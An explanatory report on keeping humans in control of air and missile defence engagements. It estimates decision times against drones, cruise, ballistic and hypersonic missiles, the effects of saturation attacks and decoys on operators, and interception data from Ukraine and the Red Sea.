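# Human control of missile defence when seconds count and electronic warfare clouds the sensors

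## How an air defence engagement works and where the human sits

Air and missile defence means finding hostile aircraft, missiles and drones in flight and stopping them before they reach their targets. It needs sensors to detect the attacker, computers to track it, and guns, missiles, jammers or lasers to stop it. An engagement is the full process of dealing with one target, from first detection to checking whether the shot worked. Computers already do much of this, but people disagree about whether they should also decide when to fire. Human approval of each shot takes seconds that a fast missile may not leave, but a machine that fires without it may destroy an airliner or a friendly jet.

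### The threats

The slowest of the common threats is the one-way attack drone, a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead and crashes into its target. A cruise missile also flies on wings under engine power, but faster, and often so low that hills and the curve of the earth hide it from radar. A ballistic missile burns its engines only in the first minutes, the boost phase, then coasts through a high arc and falls. A hypersonic glide vehicle starts on the same kind of rocket, separates from it, and glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Because it can turn as it glides, the defender can infer much less from the early part of its flight about where it will land than with a ballistic missile.

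The weapons Iran has fired at Israel take very different times to arrive. Over roughly the same distance, a ballistic missile takes 12 minutes, a cruise missile about two hours and a drone up to nine hours, according to *Iran's Missile Assault on Israel*, an explainer from the United States Institute of Peace. In April 2024 Iran fired 170 drones, more than 120 ballistic missiles and more than 30 cruise missiles, and Israel reported stopping 99 percent of them. Iran's next attack used only ballistic missiles, which gave the defence far less time to prepare.

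The US Army field manual *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023) puts Iran's Shahed drones in a class that flies at 101 to 250 knots. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) collected missile speeds from open sources for *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School. They calculated flight times by dividing each weapon's range by a single speed, which ignores acceleration and drag, so the times are rough.

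| Threat | Speed | Flight time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way attack drone (Shahed) | 190–460 km/h | up to 9 hours, Iran to Israel | U.S. Army; USIP |
| Subsonic cruise missile (Kalibr, Russia) | about 965 km/h | about 2 hours for Iranian cruise missiles, Iran to Israel | Jones and colleagues; USIP |
| Supersonic cruise missile (Moskit, Russia) | about 3,700 km/h | 4 minutes over 250 km | Jones and colleagues |
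| Short-range ballistic missile (Khalij Fars, Iran) | about 3,700 km/h | 5 minutes over 300 km | Jones and colleagues |
| Hypersonic glide vehicle (DF-17, China) | about 12,300 km/h | 12 minutes over 2,500 km | Jones and colleagues |

### The defences

Defenders arrange their weapons in layers, so that whatever gets past one meets another. The layers vary widely in range. In figures gathered by Jones and colleagues, the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects a ship, is effective to about 5.5 km and the shoulder-fired Stinger missile to 8 km. The PAC-3, one of the interceptors of the American Patriot system, reaches 20 km, the Navy's Standard Missile 2 reaches 167 km, and THAAD, a land-based system against ballistic missiles, reaches 200 km. The Standard Missile 3, which intercepts ballistic missiles above the atmosphere, has a listed range of 2,500 km. At the speeds in the table, a Moskit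 crosses the Phalanx's range in just over five seconds, which leaves no time to telephone for permission to fire.

Slow targets give defenders time to use other methods. When Iran launched at least 100 drones in June 2025, Israeli, Jordanian and other aircraft shot them down outside Israel's borders, according to The Week's *How long will it take for Iranian ballistic missiles and drones* (2025). A jammer can attack the radio link between a drone and its controller, or the satellight signal it navigates by, but the Army manual warns that advanced drones carry an inertial backup that needs no outside signal. Lasers need power instead of ammunition, but fog and smoke weaken the beam, and each target takes time because the beam must stay on one spot to damage it. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*, a newer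 American handbook treats shooting drones as the last resort, after denial and disruption, an order nobody proposes for a ballistic missile in its final minute.

### One missile, step by step

Suppose an enemy fires a ballistic missile at an air base. Satellites usually detect the launch first. Their operators predict the point of impact and pass on a warning, which is used to direct the radars near the base. A radar return is an echo, which a person or a computer must judge before it counts as an object. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine manual for American forces, calls the resulting digital record a track. A track is the system's running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity, built from repeated sensor readings. In modern systems, software does nearly all of the work of judging returns and building tracks.

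The next step is identification, which means sorting tracks into friendly, hostile, neutral and unknown. A ballistic missile is comparatively easy to identify because hardly anything else flies such a path. An aircraft that does not answer its radio is much harder. Crews can sort the tracks themselves or let the computer do it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list Patriot batteries and ships with Aegis, the US Navy's combat system, as having an automatic identification function.

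The computer then works out which launcher can reach the missile, and when. Commanders have already decided how many interceptors to fire at one target and how low the stock may run before crews must conserve them. They may also have had to consider where the debris will fall. Software can recommend which weapon to use against which target much faster than a person with a chart can.

Then a person authorises the shot, or a rule set in advance does. American doctrine splits this authority in two. Commit authority lets a unit prepare to fire, for instance by pointing a battery at a track. Firing requires engagement authority, a separate permission even when the same officer holds both. The level of command that holds engagement authority depends on the target. In the Joint Chiefs' example, the crew of a missile battery may decide to fire at a ballistic missile, and the smallest short-range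 units may fire at cruise missiles and drones, but the decision to fire at a piloted aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or higher. For the interceptors that guard the American homeland against long-range missiles, the authority originates with the President.

After launch, the crew or the computer checks whether the target is still flying. If the target is far enough away, defenders prefer to shoot, check the result and shoot again only if needed, since this saves interceptors. If it is too close for that, they can fire several interceptors at once.

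Jones and colleagues broke this sequence into 17 functions and proposed how much of each to automate, on a scale from 1 (a person does everything) to 10 (the computer does everything). They put collecting data, first detection and updating the track at level 10. They put classifying and locating the target at level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the operator. Deciding which target to deal with first was at level 5, which still requires the operator's approval. Selecting the attack and judging whether friendly forces are too close were at level 3, where the computer offers options and a person chooses. These ratings rest on the students' own estimates of risk, not on trials. Even so, their division is close to the one in the doctrine, which also automates sensing more readily than the choice to fire.

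Almost every step above depends on radio energy, so electronic warfare can disrupt it. Electronic warfare is the use of radio and radar energy to blind, deceive or disrupt an opponent's sensors and links, and the protection of one's own. An attacker may jam a radar with noise or deceive it with false echoes and decoys. Either can shorten the warning or degrade the track used to decide whether to engage. Defenders use the same methods against an incoming weapon's guidance, and they listen for enemy transmissions to help identify what is approaching. The Joint Chiefs say a sudden rise in enemy electronic warfare may also be a sign of a coming attack.

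### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in an engagement. With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire at a target until a person approves that shot. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself unless a supervisor stops it in time. With a human out of the loop, the system selects targets and fires at them with no person able to intervene in time.

Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), counts a weapon as "in the loop" if a person picked the target or a specific group of targets, even if the missile then guides itself. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, use "on the loop" for a person who controls only the planning of the automation, which is much less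 control than being able to stop each shot. A supervisor with a working stop button but only one second to press it is, for practical purposes, out of the loop, so it is more useful to ask whether anyone can still prevent a particular shot, and how many seconds they have, than to rely on a system's label.

The operator's role depends mostly on software and orders. The same radar, computer and launcher can wait for the operator to press a key (human in the loop), fire after a countdown unless the operator presses a key (human on the loop), or fire immediately. A crew could switch from the first mode to the second within a day without changing any equipment. The Joint Chiefs note that some surface-to-air systems can detect and engage automatically when there are many targets, and that commanders may move the authority to fire to a higher or lower level of command during a campaign.

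A crew can also be in the loop for one step and out of it for another. For example, an operator may approve a shot at a track that the computer labelled hostile by itself, so the human decision to fire relies on an automated classification.

The military term "autonomous operations" can also cause confusion. In American doctrine, a battery under centralised control must ask a higher headquarters for permission to fire at each track, and commanders normally use this arrangement against aircraft. Under decentralised control, the headquarters watches and steps in only when it must, for example to protect a friendly aircraft. Operations become autonomous when a battery loses all contact with its headquarters and its commander fights on under the last orders received. The term refers to this loss of contact, not to automation, so even a gun crew aiming by eye can be autonomous.

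### Rules of engagement and weapons control orders

Rules of engagement are orders that set when, and within what limits, forces may start or continue fighting. They might forbid a pilot to fire at a target beyond visual range or across a border. They do not remove a unit's right to defend itself.

These rules are too long to consult during an air battle, so commanders condense them into a one-word weapons control order. Under "hold", the strictest, units may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order from the proper authority. "Tight", the normal state, lets them fire only at targets identified as hostile. "Free" lets them fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. "Tight" and "free" differ only in how they treat unidentified targets. If a track is closing on a base and has not answered the coded radio challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF), a crew under "tight"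 must find some further reason to call it hostile before firing. Under "free", the crew may fire unless something else shows that the track is friendly.

Different orders can apply at the same time to different weapons, areas and kinds of target, so a battery may be free against ballistic missiles and tight against aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) still lists weapons control status as one of three tools air defence commanders use to run a battle, along with warning levels and fire control orders. Fire control orders govern single shots. "Hold fire", which is easily mistaken for a weapons control order, is an emergency stop that requires crews to stop firing and to prevent missiles already in the air from intercepting, if they technically can. After "cease fire", missiles already in the air continue to the target.

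The U.S. Army applies the same three words to drones. "Free" is particularly dangerous here because many friendly drones have no IFF equipment and look similar or identical to the enemy's. A crew told to shoot whatever it cannot identify as friendly will therefore shoot at some friendly drones.

None of the three orders specifies whether a person or a computer fires. Soldiers under "free" may still approve every shot by hand, and a computer under "tight" may fire unaided at every track it has labelled hostile. In the second case, avoiding mistaken shots depends on how cautiously the computer labels tracks.

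### Seconds against mistakes

In their hardest case, Jones and colleagues assume that an Aegis ship's radar detects an incoming DF-17 at 310 km, which leaves about 90 seconds until impact. They divide that time evenly among their 17 functions, giving each a little over five seconds, and the interceptor's flight must also fit within the 90 seconds. Asking a distant headquarters for permission takes up the time allotted to several functions. The delay may be even longer in peacetime at home, and the U.S. Air Force warns that coordination with local, state and federal agencies can slow the response to a threat against an air base.

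Commanders can gain time by delegating the authority to fire to lower levels, by accepting weaker evidence of identity, or by letting the computer act, but each option has drawbacks. The Army manual tells units that want a quicker response to drones to weigh it against the chance of destroying friendly ones. The Joint Chiefs write that automatic identification reduces the crew's workload and speeds up the process, but can also lead to fire on friendly forces or civilians, or protect an enemy the computer has mistaken for a friend. They also acknowledge that in a heavy attack by aircraft and cruise missiles, possibly with nuclear, chemical or biological warheads, a commander may have to accept a higher risk of friendly fire to keep a "leaker", a weapon that gets through the defence, from reaching its target.

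Cowen and Williams, who work for a human-factors company, would require the operator's active consent wherever possible, because people who only watch automation tend to stop questioning it. They make an exception when almost no time is left.

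## How many seconds are left for a decision

How often that exception applies depends on how much time defenders really have. A short formula gives a first estimate:

*decision time = (detection range − minimum intercept range) ÷ target speed − interceptor flight time − tracking and launch delay*

Dividing the distance between the point where the radar first detects the target and the minimum intercept range, the closest point at which the defender can still stop it, by the target's speed gives the total time available. Inside the minimum range, the interceptor may not have room to turn onto the target, or the wreckage may hit the ship anyway. The radar needs several looks to build a track, the launcher needs a moment to fire, and the interceptor has to fly to the meeting point. Subtracting these delays from the total leaves the decision time. If the result is negative, even an instant decision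 would be too late.

The formula assumes that the target flies straight at the defender and that both it and the interceptor keep a constant speed. Real missiles speed up, slow down and weave, so the results are only estimates.

### The radar horizon

Against a low-flying missile, the curve of the earth usually limits the detection range. From an antenna *h* metres above the surface, a straight line of sight reaches the horizon at about 3.57√*h* kilometres. Radio waves bend slightly downwards in the atmosphere, which stretches this to about 4.12√*h*. A missile above the surface comes into view from beyond that point, by a further distance that depends on its own height in the same way. Adding the two distances gives the radar horizon:

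*range in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height), with both heights in metres*

A ship's radar 20 m above the water could see a missile at 10,000 m from about 430 km away, if it were powerful enough. At 100 m the missile would come into view at about 60 km, and at 5 m only at about 28 km. Warrior Maven, a defence news site, gives the resulting shorter detection time as a reason why cruise missiles are harder to track than ballistic missiles. Doubling the mast's height to 40 m adds less than 8 km, because the distance to the horizon grows with the square root of the radar's height. An aircraft at 9,000 m has a horizon of about 400 km against a missile at 5 m, but its radar must still distinguish the missile from wave echoes.

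### A worked example

Suppose the ship with the 20 m antenna faces a missile flying 5 m above the sea. Its interceptors fly at 900 m/s and cannot hit anything closer than 2 km. Tracking and launch together take 8 seconds.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from first detection (27.6 km) to 2 km | 85 s | 30 s |
| Interceptor flight to 2 km | −2 s | −2 s |
| Tracking and launch | −8 s | −8 s |
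| Decision time | 75 s | 20 s |

The slower missile flies just below the speed of sound, like most cruise missiles, and leaves over a minute for a decision. The faster one flies less than three times as fast but cuts that time almost to a quarter, because the flight time shrinks while the delays stay the same. Russia's Moskit, which is even faster, would leave about 15 seconds.

These figures are the longest the crew can wait and still get one shot. If that shot misses, the missile is 2 km away and only the guns are left. To leave time for a second shot, the first interceptor has to meet the missile farther out. Suppose the crew needs 8 seconds to see that the first shot missed and launch again, and the second interceptor needs its 2 seconds to fly to the 2 km mark. The first interceptor must then meet the missile about 10 seconds before the missile reaches that mark.

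For the 300 m/s missile, this moves the first interception out to about 5 km and cuts the decision time from 75 to 62 seconds. For the 850 m/s missile, it moves the interception out to nearly 11 km, and the interceptor needs 12 seconds to get there. The decision time falls from 20 seconds to zero, so a crew that wants two separate chances at this missile must fire the moment the track is ready.

Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, then the US Navy's director of surface warfare, described the same trade-off in *Operations in the Red Sea* (2024), the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Pyle said a ship's crew wants to engage a threat at the longest possible range to gain "decision space" before it arrives. Firing early leaves the crew less time for the first decision but more for the next one.

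Firing two or more interceptors together saves time but uses more ammunition. According to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, standard practice is to fire two of the Patriot's newest interceptors at each ballistic missile, and up to four in difficult cases. Ukraine has too few for that, and a unit commander quoted in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Air Force* (2026) said crews were destroying such targets with one. The retired US Army colonel Robert Hamilton told PBS that, according to Ukrainian specialists, some Gulf states with larger stocks and less experience had fired four to eight Patriots at a single Iranian missile.

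### A drone, a ballistic missile and a glide vehicle

A slow drone leaves the crew the most time. If a Shahed flew at 5 m towards the ship in the example, the crew would have about eight minutes at its lowest listed speed and just over three at its highest. These figures assume that the radar detects the drone as soon as it clears the horizon, but the drone's small echo may delay detection and leave the crew less time. In The War Zone's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran's Barrages* (2026), David Shank, a retired American colonel who commanded a Patriot battalion, says that a radar that isn't searching for a target of that size and speed will miss it.

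A short-range ballistic missile flies high enough to clear the horizon early but arrives within minutes. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a class presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives flight times of 6 to 7 minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein missile and 3 to 4 minutes for its Al Samoud. It also splits a Patriot engagement into about 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify the target, and 20 seconds to prepare the launcher.

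Those delays fit easily into a four-minute flight if the defenders know of the launch at once, but less easily if the battery has only its own radar. Jones and colleagues list that radar's range as 100 km and the speed of Iran's Khalij Fars as about 1 km/s. If a PAC-3 is to intercept the missile 20 km away, the defenders have 78 seconds from the moment it enters radar range. Detection and launcher preparation take 40 of these seconds and the interceptor's flight another 14, which leaves the crew about 23 to verify the target. That is enough time if verification takes 10 seconds, but not if it takes 60.

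A hypersonic glide vehicle can fly for much longer, 12 minutes for the DF-17 compared with 5 for the Khalij Fars. The greater difficulty is that the defender does not know where it is going. Once a ballistic missile's engine stops, its path depends almost entirely on gravity and air resistance, so a computer can predict the impact point from radar readings. Shank says crews then ignore missiles that will land in empty desert.

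The error in such a prediction grows quickly with a glide vehicle. Suppose the DF-17 accelerates sideways at one g, the acceleration of a falling object. After one minute it is about 18 km off its original line, and after two minutes about 70 km. Two minutes from arrival, it could be heading for any place in a strip some 140 km wide, while a PAC-3 reaches only 20 km from its launcher. Several batteries may therefore have to prepare for a vehicle that only one of them can reach. Waiting to see where it is going uses up decision time, but firing early may waste interceptors on a target that turns away. Two weapons with the same speed and detection range can therefore leave a commander very different amounts of time to decide.

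### What the kill-chain study simulated

Jones and colleagues tried to measure how much time automation saves. They simulated whether a defence could complete all 17 functions of the "kill chain", a military name for the engagement sequence, before the weapon arrived. They had no data on how long crews need for each function, so they worked backwards from the time available.

In the team's slowest case, an American early-warning radar detects a Chinese WZ-8 drone 58.65 minutes before impact. The team assumed that an unaided crew could manage this and divided the time equally among the functions, which gave people 3.45 minutes for each. In the fastest case, an Aegis ship detects a DF-17, and the team assigned every function to the computer, at about five seconds each. They used a curve to estimate the values in between, such as 0.86 minutes per function at automation level 7.

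Each run had one target, and the team assumed that the defence always detected it and that every interceptor hit. They allowed a quarter of a second for each message to cross the network and one second for a weapon to fire after an order. They ran each case 1,000 times with small random variations in timing.

| Threat | Time available | Automation | Runs finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WZ-8 drone | 58.65 min | none | 100% |
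| DF-21D missile | 9.72 min | levels set by risk | 0% |
| DF-21D missile | 9.72 min | six functions raised | 100% |
| DF-17 glide vehicle | 1.51 min | full | 83.5% |

In the middle case, with the automation levels the team had chosen as acceptably safe, the missile always struck while the defence was still choosing its attack. The defence succeeded only after the team gave the computer a larger part in six functions. These included firing and the two functions the team had rated riskiest: choosing the attack and checking whether friendly forces were too close.

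In the simulation, full automation cut an hour's work to a minute and a half, a reduction of about 97 percent. But this result is circular, because the simulated crew took almost an hour only because the drone took that long to arrive. If the drone had been slower, the crew's time would have been longer too. The computer's five seconds per function also came from a missile's flight time, not from any test of a computer. Its 83.5 percent success rate is therefore weak evidence of how a real automated system would perform.

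Some other findings follow from the set-up. The team concluded that the "observe" stage, when the target is found and located, had the strongest effect on total time, but that stage contained seven of the 17 equally long functions. The 9.72 minutes for the DF-21D correspond to about 2,000 km of flight. But the radar in that case has a listed range of 4,828 km, which would give more than 23 minutes. The team recommended collecting real decision times.

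The comparison of the DF-21D and the DF-17 is more useful. It assumes the same speed for both missiles, so the whole difference between almost ten minutes and a minute and a half comes from how far away the defence first detects each one.

### Times reported from combat

Crews who have fought ballistic missiles describe having far less than 3.45 minutes per function to decide. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. In early 2024 Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told the television programme *60 Minutes* that a destroyer captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot at a missile flying at Mach 5 (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). Commander Justin Smith, captain of the USS Mason, gave the same figure and said the ship detects such missiles when they are one to two minutes away.

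The formula helps explain how a minute of warning can leave so few seconds for a decision. At Cooper's speed of about 1.3 km/s, a missile one minute away is 80 km off. Suppose the ship wants to meet it at 30 km with an interceptor flying at 1.2 km/s, the speed Jones and colleagues list for the Standard Missile 2. The missile reaches the meeting point in about 38 seconds, and the interceptor needs 25 seconds to get there. That leaves 13 seconds, minus any delay for tracking and launch. Neither officer gave this breakdown, and the actual interception ranges may differ.

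Commander Jeremy Robertson of the USS Carney gave a similar figure for the whole process, nine to 20 seconds "from start to finish" (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time the crew checked whether the missile was coming towards them and whether their weapons could reach it, and made sure that nobody was on deck. *60 Minutes* reported that another American destroyer used its close-in gun, the last layer of defence, to shoot down a cruise missile a mile away. At 300 m/s, a missile covers that distance in about five seconds.

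The times from Ukraine are shorter still. In hromadske's *10 seconds to destroy a missile*, Dmytro, a Patriot operator in the crew that first shot down a Russian Kinzhal missile, says no more than 10 seconds pass between receiving a warning and being ready to engage. Sometimes the crew launches as soon as the system locks on, with "maybe one second to think". He found that real missiles flew faster than those in the simulators he had trained on in the United States, and left far less time to decide. The journalist Santora describes an attack on Kyiv in which a radar blip proved within seconds to be a ballistic missile, and the defenders fired before anyone could sound the city's alarms.

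The largest official figure comes from Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar that Iran attacked in June 2025. In *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer*, General Dan Caine (2025), chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Patriot crews expected to have about 120 seconds to succeed or fail. That was the time for the whole engagement, and he said they had "only seconds" for complex decisions. But the crews had done much of their preparation earlier. Warnings of an attack had arrived that morning, most people had left the base, and headquarters had ordered the batteries to point north. When the missiles appeared, the lieutenant in charge knew roughly what was coming and from where.

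The Pentagon does not appear to have published a comparable figure for the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Accounts from that war mostly describe warning time, which is longer than decision time because it also includes the time the machinery needs. In *Army releases rare account of soldiers surviving Iranian missile attack* (Campbell, 2026), three soldiers wounded at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 27 March recalled hearing an alarm and a voice repeating "incoming" moments before the missiles arrived. They were sheltering in a bunker, so their account does not show how long the crews at the consoles had. *United States’ Air Defence in West Asia* (2026), an article in an Indian military journal, attributes the short reaction times in the Gulf to Iran's proximity, since its missiles and drones can reach nearby states within minutes.

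All these combat figures are rough because they come from interviews and briefings, not published console logs, and the speakers do not all start and stop timing at the same points. Most of the figures also come from crews who succeeded.

### When a person has enough time

Cowen and Williams expect decision cycles to approach zero against hypersonic weapons. Some engagements with slower missiles already leave almost no time. Dmytro had one second, and a second shot at the 850 m/s missile in the example leaves little more. Many others allow longer, with 75 seconds for the subsonic missile in the example (about a minute with a second shot in reserve) and several minutes for a slow drone. A person has time to approve each of these shots if the targets come one at a time. The Red Sea crews made their decisions against ballistic missiles in less than 20 seconds. This shows that trained people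 can act that fast when they know what to expect, but not how often they would be right about a less obvious target.

Attacks also succeed for reasons unrelated to the operator's speed. RUSI's *Iskander*, an analysis from a British defence institute, reports that Ukraine intercepted none of the Iskander or Kinzhal missiles in 273 of 345 attacks. The institute cautions that many targets may have been outside the reach of Ukraine's six Patriot batteries. Ukraine says it has too few batteries and interceptors, according to CP24's *Why Russia’s ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defences* (2026). Faster approval would not help where no launcher is in range or no interceptors are left.

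Defenders can gain time by detecting the missile farther away. Each extra kilometre of detection range adds 3.3 seconds against a missile at 300 m/s, 1.2 seconds at 850 m/s and 0.3 seconds against the DF-17. Detecting the DF-17 100 km farther away would add about 29 seconds, more than the entire time the Red Sea captains described. Jamming reduces the time available by shortening the radar's detection range.

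Extra warning can also come from sources other than the radar that guides the shot. Dmytro said new tools for detecting ballistic missiles earlier had given his crew slightly more time, even though the Patriot could still hit them only near the end of their flight. In the Red Sea, Rear Admiral Marc Miguez told *60 Minutes*, Houthi scout drones tended to appear five or ten minutes before a missile launch, so spotting one served as a warning. According to Defense One (2025), the crew of the destroyer USS Stockdale prepared even earlier, using analysis from a local naval headquarters to adjust the ship's radar and tactics at least three times in the six to nine hours before an attack. This preparation left the crew less to work out once a missile was in the air, though it gave them no extra seconds.

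An attacker can also shorten this time by striking radars. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that during the 2026 war Iran struck radars and satellite communications at American bases in five Gulf states. The losses reportedly included a long-range THAAD radar in Jordan. Based on figures from Jones and colleagues, such a radar can see a Khalij Fars for its entire five-minute flight, while a Patriot radar alone sees it for about a minute and a half. Shank told The War Zone that one Patriot battery can use another's radar if its own fails, provided the two are close enough and still connected to the network.

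## When there are too many targets for the operators

Crews can also run out of time when every target is slow. A Shahed flying low at a ship may leave three to eight minutes for a decision, which is plenty for one drone. If 40 arrive together, the minutes available for most of them pass while the operators are busy with other tracks. A saturation attack involves more simultaneous targets than the defence can handle, and it can exhaust the operators' attention, among other resources.

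### The crew as a queue

The crew's work can be treated as a queue, like customers at a counter, except that a target left waiting too long is lost. The result depends on how often tracks arrive, how many seconds each decision takes, how many operators share the work, and how long a track can wait before it expires. If a group of tracks must all have decisions within a fixed time, the most a crew can clear is:

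*tracks cleared = operators × time available ÷ seconds per decision*

Suppose operators have four minutes to decide on 40 drones, and each decision takes 15 seconds. One operator can decide on 16, leaving 24 undecided when time runs out. Two can decide on 32, and three can finish all 40 with time to spare. The 15 seconds is an assumption, near the low end of the 10 to 60 seconds that Bertuccelli's presentation gave for verifying a target with Patriot. At 60 seconds per decision, one operator could decide on only four drones, so the defence would need ten operators.

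These are best cases, in which nobody pauses and no two operators pick the same track. Irregular arrivals make things worse. In a long attack, tracks bunch together, and a queue forms even if the operator is fast enough on average. For one operator, fixed decision times and random arrivals, queueing theory gives:

*average wait = seconds per decision × busy share ÷ (2 × (1 − busy share))*

The busy share is the fraction of the time the operator spends deciding. With a track every 20 seconds on average, the operator is busy 75 percent of the time and a track waits about 22 seconds. With a track every 16 seconds, the busy share is 94 percent and the wait is almost two minutes. Arrivals have risen by a quarter and the wait has grown fivefold. A subsonic missile that allows 75 seconds for a decision would usually expire in such a queue. (The formula ignores expiry. Real queues stay shorter because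 targets drop out of them, and each of those may become a leaker.)

### Decoys, groups and flagged tracks

An attacker can lengthen the queue cheaply by adding decoys. Russia launches imitation drones called Parodiya alongside its Shaheds, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). Suppose 40 decoys join the 40 armed drones in the example, and an operator needs the full 15 seconds to tell whether a track is a decoy. One operator still examines 16 tracks, but on average only eight are armed. The three operators who could manage the original raid now reach, on average, 24 of the 40 armed drones. False radar echoes also add to the load, as does a single drone that two sensors report as two tracks.

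The defence can instead cut the number of decisions. An operator might approve tracks in groups of eight, spending 30 seconds on each group, or check only the tracks that the software flags as doubtful, which in this example is one in five.

| Arrangement | Operator time needed | One operator, in 4 minutes | Two operators, in 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tracks, one by one | 600 s | 16 | 32 |
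| 40 armed drones and 40 decoys, one by one | 1,200 s | 16, about 8 armed | 32, about 16 armed |
| 40 tracks in groups of eight | 150 s | all 40 | all 40 |
| 40 tracks, one in five flagged | 120 s | all 40 | all 40 |

Both shortcuts give most tracks less human attention. In a group of eight, the operator has less than four seconds per track and may miss a friendly aircraft among them. With flagging, nobody looks at 32 of the 40 tracks. If the software mislabels one in every hundred of those, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one unseen mistake in a raid this size is about 27 percent. Flagging also saves less time if the attacker can make more tracks look doubtful. Once the software flags more than 16 of the 40, a single operator falls behind again.

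Ukraine already has a related problem on the offensive side. Its Avengers software searches drone and camera footage for targets and can identify up to 12,000 a week, or about one every 50 seconds, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, though many analysts share the work. The article warns that tired people will "rubber-stamp" what they cannot properly check. It recommends limiting how many priority alerts each person receives and treating approval rates near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning sign. In air defence, the drones behind the withheld alerts keep coming, so somebody has to decide in advance whether the software fires at them or lets them pass.

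### Which interceptor goes to which target

Approving a target does not settle what to fire at it. Matching interceptors to targets is known as weapon-target assignment, and the usual aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

*expected damage = for every target, (damage if it gets through × chance that every interceptor sent at it misses), added together*

Assigning interceptors is difficult because the best shot at one target depends on all the others. Suppose two missiles are approaching and two batteries have one interceptor left each. Battery A has a 90 percent chance of hitting the first missile and an 80 percent chance of hitting the second. Battery B can reach only the first, with a 70 percent chance of hitting it. A crew that takes the missiles in order and picks the best shot each time fires A at the first, and then has nothing that can reach the second. On average, 1.1 missiles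 get through. Firing B at the first and A at the second gives a lower chance of hitting the first missile, but cuts the average to 0.5.

A person can see this with two missiles, but with ten interceptors and ten targets there are ten billion ways to assign them, and with 40 of each the number has 65 digits. The problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is sure to find the best answer quickly in every large case. Computers can still find good answers fast and recalculate after each hit or miss, while a person working through the list one target at a time tends to repeat the mistake with battery A.

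Splitting the work among more people can also waste interceptors. If 40 crews with one interceptor each chose at random among 40 drones, without communicating, about 14 or 15 drones would have nothing fired at them while others would be targeted two or three times. Real crews avoid the worst of this by dividing the sky into sectors, but one sector can be overwhelmed while the crew in the next is idle.

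Automatic assignment still depends on human judgement about the inputs. Someone must decide, preferably before an attack, how important a power station is compared with a barracks. During an attack, an operator with 15 seconds to approve a plan covering 40 targets can reject an obvious error but cannot check whether the plan is a good one.

### How large the attacks have become

Russia's attacks on Ukraine show how many drones and missiles a defence may now face. The average wave grew from about 100 in 2022 to nearly 300 in 2025, according to CSIS's *The New Salvo War*, and the gap between major strikes shrank from about a month to as little as two days. One barrage in September 2025 contained more than 800, according to CSIS's *Russia's Massed Strikes*.

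Most of these weapons are drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* counts about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in October 2025, a ratio of nearly 24 to one. Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which helps produce a monthly monitor of the air war, gives almost the same number of drones for that month but 270 missiles, a ratio of about 20 to one.

The table below shows what share Ukraine stopped. The figures up to July 2026 come from that monitor, including Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XVIII* and the next issue, *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026). The November figures come from *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, by the anonymous blogger Owl Insight (2026). The table omits the blogger's missile totals because they show more missiles shot down than launched.

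| Month | Drones launched | Drones stopped | Cruise missiles stopped | Ballistic missiles stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 80% | – | – |
| May 2026 | about 7,500 | 91.5% | 78% | 26% |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | 90.1% | 79% | 41% |
| July 2026 | 4,861 | 86.8% | 68% | 28% |
| November 2026 | 6,421 | 82% | – | – |

Ukraine now sends even more drones at Russia. Russia's defence ministry reported shooting down 15,800 Ukrainian drones in November 2026, including a record 1,441 in one night, according to Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). The ministry does not publish how many got through, so these counts give no interception rate.

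Operators run out of attention when dozens of drones converge on one place within a few minutes. Nationwide totals, even ones this large, cannot show how often that happens. The record of 1,441 covers the 12 hours from eight in the evening, so Russia reported a kill every 30 seconds on average. At 15 seconds each, one person could approve that many shots in six hours, and Russia has many crews.

The Ukrainian rates also fit poorly with the idea that the number of targets is the main problem. Ukraine stopped its highest share of drones in May, the month with the most launches in the table. In July Russia launched 15 percent fewer than in June, yet more of them got through. During the major strikes on Kyiv covered by Kyiv Dialogue, the defence stopped 93 to 96 percent of drones, which was better than the national average. The capital may have had stronger defences, though.

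Welsch attributes the decline mainly to newer jet-powered drones, some about three times as fast as the older Shahed. In the last full week of November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of the jet-powered Shaheds and 91 percent of the other drones, h.ua reported. Faster drones leave operators less time for each decision, which lengthens the queue, but they are also harder to catch. The figures do not separate the two effects.

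### When the interceptors run out

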